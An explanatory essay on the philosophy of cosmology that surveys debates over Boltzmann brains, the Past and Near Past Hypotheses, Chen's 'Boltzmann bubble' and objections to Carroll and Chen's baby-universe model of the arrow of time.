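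Adlam argues that in cases like Dr Evil's, reason requires only that our probabilities be consistent. Assigning equal probabilities feels natural because we are used to cases like the waking-up one. Being a Boltzmann brain is like being Dr Evil's duplicate, so we can think it likely or unlikely without being irrational.

If she is right, Carroll can't accuse Winsberg of breaking a rule of reason. But her argument also weakens the Near Past Hypothesis as a postulate of physics, since she thinks that such free choices can't support scientific conclusions. She suggests that scientists might take for granted that they are not Boltzmann brains, because a Boltzmann brain has no prospect of doing science. The assumption gains some justification in retrospect if the beliefs they arrive at fit together and support it. This resembles Winsberg's defence, but without an added law about where we are.

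Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider deliberately favouring observers who are not deceived. They see a good reason to try this, because many replies to scepticism explain why I may trust my own senses, for instance because I could not inquire into anything otherwise, but not why I should trust everyone else's. If I am equally likely to be any of the observers, trusting my own senses requires trusting theirs too. So if engineers seemed about to build machines that feed false experiences to vast numbers of brains, I could keep trusting my senses only by being confident that the project would fail.

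Favouring undeceived observers has its own drawbacks. Suppose a woman lives only on Monday and is not deceived. That night someone tosses a fair coin. A deceived person is born on Tuesday if it lands heads, and an undeceived person if it lands tails. Nobody else ever exists. Suppose also that heads and tails have equal probability, that each outcome's probability is divided among the people in it, and that a deceived person counts for a tenth as much as an undeceived one. The woman's share is then 10/11 of the heads outcome but only 1/2 of the tails outcome. So if she knows that it is Monday, she should be about 65% (20/31) confident that the fair coin will land heads, even though nobody has tossed it yet.

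Dogramaci and colleagues can avoid this result with a different rule, which allows for the possibility that one never existed. But that rule does not help with a second case. A person with her eyes closed knows that the wall in front of her will look red when she opens them, and there is a tiny chance that trick lighting will be the cause. She expects the same experience either way, so she should learn nothing about the lighting from it. Yet the bias counts against trick lighting only once her eyes are open and she is deceived. She can therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal just by looking.

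Neither result follows from the Near Past Hypothesis if everyone in these cases lives before the first equilibrium, because they all then count equally. The coin stays at 50% and the red wall carries no information. Dogramaci and colleagues mention a similar rule that heavily discounts everyone outside the universe's early epoch, but they call it a "brute force solution" and do not recommend it. The rule doesn't explain why a late date should make an observer less likely to be me. The obvious explanation, that nearly all late observers are deceived, appeals to the same bias that causes trouble with the coin and the wall.

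### Why the standard account needs the assumption

Chen argues that the standard account can't explain the direction of time without something like the Near Past Hypothesis. He reaches this conclusion by first trying weaker assumptions. If every stretch of time is equally likely to be ours, we should expect to be in equilibrium, where nobody can live. If instead we are equally likely to be any brain with our experiences, we are probably Boltzmann brains.

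Chen then assumes that the Earth, the solar system and the Milky Way really exist around us now. But the smallest fluctuation that contains them has its lowest entropy now, so its inhabitants have real surroundings, but the past they remember did not happen. If the universe lasts long enough, such fluctuations vastly outnumber histories that begin with a big bang. The standard account therefore predicts that entropy was higher yesterday, unless it includes an assumption about which epoch we live in.

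Chen calls this conclusion the Self-Location Thesis and rewrites Winsberg's assumption as a probability distribution. The distribution gives zero probability to our being anyone outside the first epoch, and equal probability to our being each ordinary observer inside it who has our current experiences. This version also covers universes in which several people in the first epoch share our experiences. Chen is unsure whether to treat it as a law of physics or as a rule of rationality.

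Chen reports that in a separate paper on the foundations of statistical mechanics, Winsberg had himself used the need for such an assumption to object to the philosopher Barry Loewer's view that the laws of biology, psychology and economics owe their status as laws to fundamental physics. If fundamental physics needs a postulate about where *we* are, it is less clear that objective laws alone can give those other laws their status. So the assumption that Winsberg offers Carroll as a simple repair also limits what defenders of the standard account can claim it explains.

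### The same remedy for the fluctuation theory

Chen's main objection is that the same remedy is available to the fluctuation theory, Boltzmann's second proposal, which has no Past Hypothesis. Chen adds to this theory a Medium Entropy Hypothesis, according to which we live in a fluctuation much larger than a single brain but much smaller than a big bang.

The hypothesis also has to specify that the contents of the fluctuation match one another in the usual ways. Most fluctuations of the right size would contain a photograph of Barack Obama but no Obama, or Napoleon's left shoe but not his right. Chen therefore allows only those present macrostates that the standard account allows under the Near Past Hypothesis. Both theories then give our present evidence E the same probability. With F for the fluctuation theory and M for the standard account, each including its assumption about where we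 are, Bayes's theorem gives

P(F | E) / P(M | E) = [P(F) / P(M)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | M)].

The last ratio is 1, so the evidence does not change the relative probability of the two theories. If they began roughly equally probable and have no other rivals, each ends up at about 50%.

In the fluctuation theory, entropy is at its lowest now and rises in both directions of time. If the theory is true, we had more wrinkles five years ago than we do today, and the younger faces in our photographs never existed. We would have to be about 50% confident that most of our beliefs about the past are false, and we would also have to doubt our beliefs about the present and future. For example, someone who believes that tigers are dangerous may be relying on lessons that never took place.

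Chen calls such a region a Boltzmann bubble. It is harder to dismiss than a Boltzmann brain, because the people in it have real bodies and see real objects. Dogramaci grants for the sake of argument that our evidence includes facts such as having hands or seeing a cat. That evidence rules out our being isolated brains, but it doesn't rule out our living in a bubble, because a bubble also contains hands and cats.

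### The 500-year bubble

The natural reply is that the bubble theory is unstable too, because if the fluctuation reached its lowest point just now, the experiments behind statistical mechanics never happened. Chen answers by moving the lowest point back 500 years, as Rovelli and Wolpert do in their variant. The experiments then did happen, though the Middle Ages did not.

He resists moving it back further because deeper fluctuations are exponentially rarer. A 501-year bubble is much less common than a 500-year one, and a 14-billion-year one is rarer still. Similarly, if we know that a ball drawn from an urn is blue, and most of the blue balls are navy, we should bet that it is navy.

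This is a serious problem for the transcendental defence. Dogramaci uses the bubble against a similar argument by Albert, pointing out that we could have good evidence for the laws of motion and still doubt the Past Hypothesis. If Winsberg's argument justifies assuming only what our evidence for physics requires, we may be entitled to assume a few centuries of genuine history but not the big bang.

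But 500 years may not be enough for the cosmology that worries Carroll. Astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating by studying light from exploding stars that had travelled for billions of years. In a 500-year bubble, they would have measured that light, but no star would have emitted it. Their measurements would therefore not be evidence of acceleration, and so not evidence that the universe is heading for de Sitter space and endless fluctuations. For the measurements to count as evidence, the bubble has to reach back billions of years, which makes it much more like the standard history. Chen could base the fluctuation theory on something other than dark energy, such as a universe with a limited number of possible states, but he would then need evidence for that.

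The choice of 500 years is also awkward. Counting fluctuations favours 499 years over 500, and repeating this step leads back to the present moment. Chen stops at 500 because a shorter history would undermine the theory's own evidence. So he puts the need for evidence above the counting up to 500 years, then uses the counting to reject anything longer. Someone who includes cosmology in the evidence could use the same reasoning to demand a much longer history.

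Chen also accepts that physicists don't know whether suitable fluctuations occur at all. If we are 60% confident that they are impossible, we can be at most about 20% confident in the bubble theory. That is less alarming than 50%, but still far more confidence than most people would have in the idea that the Middle Ages never happened.

### Simplicity and priors

Since Chen designed the two theories to fit the evidence equally well, the simplest way to resist him is to give the bubble theory a lower prior. We usually give sceptical hypotheses low priors because they are complex. A full theory of Descartes's evil demon, for example, would need laws for the demon's behaviour. But the bubble theory uses the same dynamics as the standard account, and each theory makes one assumption about where we are.

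Critics might object that Chen defines the bubble's contents by reference to the standard account. Dogramaci thinks this doesn't matter, because the way we pick something out need not make it more complex. We can refer to an event as "the cause of the fire" without implying that it is more complicated than the fire.

A better complaint is that the 500-year version's turning point is arbitrary. Chen compares it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. He replies that the standard account also has turning points, but they are further away. This does not fully answer the complaint, because the standard account's low point is at the beginning of the universe, while Chen chose 500 years to protect a particular body of evidence.

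Dogramaci argues that relying on simplicity creates a new problem. If the Past Hypothesis deserves a high prior because a low-entropy state at one end of history is simple, then so does a mirror-image Future Hypothesis, which puts a similar state as far in our future as the first is in our past. If both are true, entropy peaks today and will fall from now on, so omelettes will turn back into eggs and adults will shrink into children.

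Dogramaci concedes that the Past Hypothesis predicts our observations of melting ice better than the Future Hypothesis does, but says this is the wrong comparison because both hypotheses could be true. The alternative to the Future Hypothesis is a high-entropy future. Given the Past Hypothesis and our present evidence, either future is consistent with everything we have seen, so we can choose between them only by their priors.

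Winsberg's transcendental argument gives us a reason to treat the past and the future differently, which simplicity alone cannot do. Having evidence requires reliable records of past experiments, but it does not require a low-entropy future. However, the argument has difficulty reaching back to the big bang. If we use simplicity to extend the genuine past that far from 500 years, Dogramaci can again ask why simplicity doesn't also favour a low-entropy future.

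Winsberg sees three possible responses. We could allow any consistent set of priors, but then a flat-earther's beliefs would be as reasonable as ours. We could extrapolate from melting ice and spreading smoke to the whole history of the universe, which he considers a weak basis for cosmology. Or we could conclude that the laws are not time-symmetric, as in some theories where quantum states collapse at random. He finds this the least bad option, though he is uncomfortable with using philosophy to settle an empirical question. Even then, we might need the Near Past Hypothesis, because asymmetric laws could block the faulty calculation about the past without preventing brains from fluctuating into existence in the far future.

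Albert suggested another answer to Chen in correspondence. We could take the normal procedures of scientific inference as given and adopt whatever assumptions they need, which might include the Near Past Hypothesis but not its medium-entropy rival. This is close to Winsberg's defence but assumes more at the start. Scientists normally infer ancient impacts from craters and ancient animals from fossils, so their procedures support a past much longer than 500 years. Carroll could accept the same starting point and still want a cosmology without Boltzmann brains, because it would let us trust these inferences without a separate postulate about when we live.

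## Whether the low-entropy beginning needs explaining and whether a multiverse explains it

Carroll wants the same cosmology to explain why the universe began with so little entropy. Carroll and Chen estimate the amount in *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2004). In units of Boltzmann's constant, the matter and radiation in the observable universe have an entropy of about 10^88. A single black hole of a million solar masses, like those at the centres of many galaxies, has about 10^89, and all such black holes together have about 10^99. If all the observable mass collapsed into one black hole, its entropy would be about 10^121. The early universe had no black holes, so its entropy was about 10^88, or 10^33 times less than it could have been. Entropy is the logarithm of the volume of possible states, so the volumes differ by a far larger factor.

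### Whether the beginning is improbable

The standard account replies to Carroll that probabilities exist only within the initial macrostate. In *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)*, Winsberg admits that this reply is "somewhat question begging", because it assumes the point in dispute, that volume shouldn't guide our expectations across the whole space of states. He notes that Carroll's view has a long tradition behind it, and he leaves the question open.

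Carroll's best argument, which does not require the beginning to have a probability, appears in the discussion under his blog post answering Callender, *Does This Ontological Commitment Make Me Look Fat?* He says that volume is "clearly not" the correct probability distribution for the early universe, and that this failure is a clue. Similarly, if all the dark grains on a beach lie in one pile, there is probably a reason, whereas a thorough mix of light and dark grains needs no explanation.

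A reader, Igor Khavkine, objected that the pile surprises us because we have seen many other beaches, whereas we have only one universe. Carroll and Chen had partly answered this in 2004 by pointing out that we also have only one set of physical laws, and physicists still look for deeper principles behind them. This justifies looking for an explanation of the low-entropy start, but it doesn't show that there is one. Callender could accept that the search is justified. In a comment on the post, he objected to people "knowing" in advance that the low entropy is a big problem, because this closes off other possibilities.

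Carroll and Callender also disagree about how to judge whether an explanation assumes too much. An interviewer had summarised Callender as saying that a multiverse is too large and untestable a commitment to be worth making to explain the low-entropy beginning. Carroll replies that we should count a theory's separate ideas, not the objects it implies. He argues that the set of all integers is no more extravagant than the set of integers up to a googol. Callender agrees that nobody rejected the electron because there would be too many of them, but he thinks the number of objects must matter to some extent when two theories predict the same phenomena.

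Another commenter, Moshe, made a point that matters more for the Carroll–Chen model. To explain a feature of our universe by appeal to other universes, we need to know what they are like, how they arise and how to compare their numbers. Each of these may require a further assumption, even if the theory that predicts these universes is simple. Carroll called this a fair criticism of the present state of the theory but hoped a better theory would supply the answers.

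### How the model works

Carroll and Chen start by denying that entropy has a maximum. They compare the universe to a particle that comes in from infinity, climbs a slope, turns round and goes back to infinity. Except at the turning point, the particle is always moving up or down. If entropy behaves similarly, nearly every moment has an arrow of time, and the arrow doesn't require a special starting state.

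They then ask what high entropy looks like once gravity matters. A large cloud of gas clumps together and eventually forms a black hole, which slowly evaporates into radiation. The radiation thins out as space expands. The natural end state is therefore almost empty space, which has little entropy per unit of volume but a great deal in total. If dark energy is constant, this end state is de Sitter space.

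The faint heat of de Sitter space makes the inflaton fluctuate. This hypothetical field drives inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion. Very occasionally, the field in a tiny region jumps high enough to start inflation that never completely ends. Parts of the region stop inflating, heat up and develop into universes like ours. Carroll and Chen estimate the chance of such a jump, in a region just large enough for it, at about 10^(−10^(10^56)). Since the empty space lasts forever and keeps growing, such jumps still happen infinitely often.

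A region ready to inflate has an entropy of only about 10^12, far below that of our present universe. A state picked at random would therefore be much more likely to be our present universe than such a region. Carroll and Chen answer that the region arises from empty space rather than being picked at random. They expect it to be easier for one wave in the inflaton field to jump than for a vast number of particles to arrange themselves into a hot young universe, though they say this needs a proper calculation.

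The same process runs in both directions of time from a moment of minimum entropy. Space empties out and produces new universes in each direction, so observers on either side think of those on the other side as living in their past. Carroll and Chen say that the state at the minimum leaves no observable trace on our universe.

### Whether an arrow can arise this way

The model seems to conflict with the argument that the Past Hypothesis is necessary. That argument implies that, without the hypothesis, we should expect entropy to be at its minimum now. Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì (2016) examine the conflict in *Is the Hypothesis About a Low Entropy Initial State of the Universe*, using a simple example they credit to Carroll.

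The example is a gas of N particles that move in straight lines through infinite space without colliding. Let y be their average squared distance from the centre. For any history of the gas,

y(t) = A(t − τ)² + B,

where A, B and the turning point τ are constants for that history. If we describe the gas only by its size, its entropy is

S = ((3N − 5)/2) k log y + constant.

In every history, therefore, entropy falls before τ and rises after it, so an arrow of time appears on each side without any special choice of state. This result depends on which variables define entropy. If entropy were defined by the finer variables of the kinetic theory of gases, it would never change in this example.

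Goldstein and colleagues then compare two ways of asking how far the gas is from its turning point. If we fix its present size, most of the possible states lie close to the turning point. In a simplified version of the example, over 90% of the probability lies within two units of time of it. But in any single history, which lasts forever, those few units are a negligible fraction of the time. The two answers are compatible because the total volume of states is infinite, and an average over infinitely many states depends on how we group them or where we cut them off.

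This shows that an arrow without a Past Hypothesis is mathematically possible, but not that we are far from the minimum. To support that claim, Goldstein and colleagues rely on evidence we have before any theory of microstates. Dinosaur bones, for instance, usually lie near other dinosaur bones, which suggests that there were dinosaurs. The approach resembles Albert's suggestion that we take ordinary scientific inference as given. It lets Carroll drop the low-entropy beginning as a separate law, but he still needs to trust the records.

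### Winsberg's five commitments

Winsberg tests the model against five commitments that he attributes to Carroll:

1. We should expect the universe to have begun in its highest-entropy macrostate, so we may not simply postulate a Past Hypothesis.
2. A good theory makes it very unlikely that we are Boltzmann brains, without the help of a Near Past Hypothesis.
3. The second law applies to everything there is.
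4. The microscopic laws are reversible and conserve information, and the space of possible states never changes.
5. There is only one notion of time, with no external clock.

A universe that starts with maximum entropy can't gain any more, yet the entropy of ours is increasing. Our surroundings could be a fluctuation to lower entropy, but then we would probably be Boltzmann brains.

Winsberg argues that the model avoids the problem only by changing the meaning of "universe". The universe that begins with the highest entropy is the original empty one, but the universe whose entropy keeps rising is the whole multiverse. If the multiverse's entropy has no upper limit, the multiverse has no highest-entropy state to begin in. He also asks why we should treat the states of a single universe as equally likely once there can be many universes.

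Part of this objection misdescribes the 2004 paper. Winsberg writes that a universe "is created" at some arbitrary point in time and discusses its initial state. But Carroll and Chen's model has no first moment. They specify a state at an arbitrary moment and follow it forward and backward in time, and they deny that a state of maximum entropy exists. Carroll's book gives Winsberg more support. In a passage quoted in *On the Carroll-Chen Model* (Weaver 2013), Carroll says that the entropy at this "middle moment" was as high as it could be for a single connected universe with positive vacuum energy.

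Although Carroll's model has no first moment, he still needs to say which states are typical at the moment he chooses. Nikolić, in his *Comment on "Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time"*, points out that at a typical moment in the model's history, entropy rises in only one direction of time, so the moment from which it rises in both is unusual. Carroll could answer that every history of the expanding gas also has one unusual moment, and that this doesn't make the history itself surprising. But to claim that almost any state would lead to new universes, he needs a way to measure what share of states would do so, and this part of Winsberg's objection stands.

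### Time and probability in the multiverse

Winsberg next objects to the claim that the multiverse's entropy increases over time. In Carroll's book, a baby universe forms at the end of a narrow throat, which then collapses and leaves two disconnected spacetimes. No interval of time or space relates events in one to events in the other. So Carroll seems to need the external clock he rejects in order to say that total entropy is higher later.

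Weaver credits this objection to Winsberg and develops it. The baby universe's own time can't govern the process that creates it, and the parent's time doesn't extend into the baby after they separate. Carroll could use the parent's time to date each separation and say that the number of separations keeps growing, but this wouldn't let him compare the entropy inside universes that have already separated.

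The objection has less force against the 2004 paper, in which Carroll and Chen let the inflaton fluctuate upwards without quantum tunnelling. They also describe the whole spacetime with a global time coordinate, though no observer could detect that coordinate. The later version uses a tunnelling process proposed by Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven, in which the universes separate completely.

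Winsberg also raises an objection from quantum mechanics. Carroll's commitment to reversible laws leads him to a version of the many-worlds interpretation, in which the quantum state never collapses. If a baby universe may or may not form, the complete state contains both outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether it then makes sense to call one of them likely, and Winsberg knows of no accepted definition of entropy for such a mixture of different arrangements of universes. These are real gaps, although the problem with likelihood affects every use of probability in many-worlds quantum mechanics.

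Winsberg makes a different objection in his conclusion, that the model requires a "time-asymmetric" interpretation of quantum mechanics. The body of his paper doesn't support this. The interpretation he discusses there keeps the reversible Schrödinger equation at all times, and he says Carroll favours it for that reason. The fair criticism is that the model depends on an unsettled account of probability.

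### Counting big bangs and brains

Winsberg's last objection is that the multiverse may not get rid of the Boltzmann brains. He accepts that the sceptical argument is weaker in a multiverse, where big bangs also occur endlessly. But each new universe seems to add exactly one big bang and innumerable brains, so he still finds it plausible that we are probably among the brains.

An invented example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose that each block of empty space produces 1,000 baby universes and one Boltzmann brain, and that each baby universe eventually empties out and then contains an endless series of such blocks.

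| What we count | Big bangs | Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|
| One block and the universes it produces | 1,000 | 1 |
| One universe up to its thousandth block | 1 | 1,000 |
| One universe up to its millionth block | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| One universe forever | 1 | no limit |

Big bangs outnumber Boltzmann brains by 1,000 to 1 when counted by block, but brains outnumber big bangs without limit when counted by universe. Both counts describe the same multiverse, and they differ in whether each big bang is counted in the block that produced it or in the universe it began. Giving each big bang billions of ordinary observers would not change the result of the count by universe, because brains would eventually outnumber any finite number of observers.

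We could try to settle the matter by counting births and brains up to a chosen time on a shared clock. If every universe completes one block per tick, one universe becomes 1,001 after the first tick and 1,002,001 after the second. By then there have been 1,002,000 births and 1,002 brains, which again gives a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Big bangs outnumber brains because most universes are still very young whenever we stop counting. But if Winsberg is right about time, disconnected universes don't share a clock.

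When both kinds of event happen infinitely often, their ratio depends on the order in which we count them, and the physics may not specify an order. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

### Carroll's reply in 2012

Carroll conceded a good deal when he responded to Winsberg's paper in *The Arrow of Time in a Restless Universe*. In 2004 he had been fairly confident that baby universes form, but he was now less sure. Anthony Aguirre and Matthew Johnson had studied the tunnelling events that would create them and reached pessimistic conclusions, and work in another approach to quantum gravity looked no more promising. Carroll still considered baby universes an allowable hypothesis while he looked for better-founded alternatives.

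He also accepted that counting observers is a legitimate problem, which gets harder once new universes disconnect. He still thought his model did better than most versions of eternal inflation, because a baby universe seems easier to make than an observer. A region ready to inflate can be almost arbitrarily small, whereas an observer must be large enough to think.

This would help with the count by block, but his own published estimates suggest the opposite. In 2017 Carroll put the rate for brains at about e^(−10^66). Carroll and Chen's 2004 estimate for the start of inflation, 10^(−10^(10^56)), is far smaller. They called that figure a minimum and said the true chance could well be larger, and tunnelling might have a different rate. One start of eternal inflation also produces endless universes, so even very rare starts could lead to infinitely many ordinary observers. But those universes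 later empty out and can produce endless brains, which brings back the measure problem.

The model also can't easily use the decay of empty space to limit the number of Boltzmann brains. Carroll explains in his 2017 paper that decay solves the problem only if roughly one bubble of new vacuum forms in each region the size of the observable universe over a time comparable to the universe's present age. If decay is slower, space expands faster than the bubbles can fill it. Carroll and Chen require this slower decay so that the empty space that produces new universes never runs out.

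Carroll also conceded that there is what he called a "genericity problem". He thinks the arrow of time can have a dynamical origin only if the space of states is infinite, but then it is unclear what counts as a generic state. If any finite number of universes can grow, one might ask why there weren't infinitely many already. Carroll called this "a legitimate question, but not a show-stopper", because simple examples without an equilibrium state exist. The problem is close to Winsberg's complaint about the highest-entropy state. Carroll does not answer Winsberg's objection about probability in many-worlds quantum mechanics in the post.

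In a comment on the post, the physicist Daniel Harlow suggested another source for the arrow of time. Some kinds of vacuum may decay into states that never decay back, much as gas leaks from a box into infinite space and doesn't return. Carroll was unconvinced by Raphael Bousso's version of this idea because it treated the past and future differently, which he considered a bit of a cheat.

### Whether entropy can grow without limit

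Weaver thinks the model fails even as an explanation of our low-entropy beginning. In 2004 Carroll and Chen described a fluctuation without tunnelling, but Carroll later relied on tunnelling, a process he has called extremely speculative. Weaver argues that an explanation has to be at least approximately true, and that we can't judge whether the model meets this standard until we know which process it involves. This is a good reason not to treat the model as an established explanation, but Carroll offers it only as a candidate.

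Weaver's argument about entropy is more damaging if it works. In de Sitter space, the entropy any observer can observe has a limit, about 10^122 for our universe. Weaver argues that the best explanation of this limit is that de Sitter space has only a finite number of independent quantum states. Its entropy would then have a maximum, so the universe would eventually repeat itself and produce Boltzmann brains.

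Carroll accepts the limit for a single observer. In a book passage he reproduces in *From Eternity to Book Club*, he says that the visible part of de Sitter space has finite entropy while space as a whole grows without bound. The disagreement is about whether one observer's region contains a complete description of the universe or only part of it. Carroll and Chen assume without proof that it contains only part. Weaver argues, by inference to the best explanation, that the description is complete, but he doesn't prove it either. He also doubts that entropy produced in a completely separate universe can count as an increase in its parent's entropy.

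### Removing the fluctuations

Boddy and colleagues argue that de Sitter space settles into an unchanging state, which would avoid Boltzmann brains without any need to count observers. Carroll's 2017 paper reports two challenges to this argument. Seth Lloyd showed that if we count an event as real whenever it belongs to a suitably consistent quantum history, brains occur in almost any cosmology, even in empty space at zero temperature. Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel pointed out that a region can look unchanging by itself while its possible contents, including observers, are correlated with different records outside it. Someone who accepts many worlds should then say that those observers exist. Carroll doubts that ordinary cosmic evolution produces such a state, but he thinks both challenges deserve more study.

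The proposal also requires infinitely many quantum states, as the Carroll–Chen model does. One way to get them is for the underlying theory to allow another kind of empty space with exactly zero vacuum energy. If Weaver is right that the number is finite, real fluctuations return and the proposal fails too.

If the proposal succeeds, however, it probably also prevents baby universes from forming. Carroll and Chen's 2004 calculation uses only the thermal fluctuations of de Sitter space, which Boddy and colleagues say do not really happen. Tunnelling from the same unchanging state would face a similar difficulty. Carroll had noted in 2012 that his model needs thermal fluctuations to create universes, so "there is always some possibility of making observers as well". Without those fluctuations, he could meet the demand for a cosmology free of Boltzmann brains and would not need the Near Past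 Hypothesis, but he would lose the process meant to explain the low-entropy beginning.
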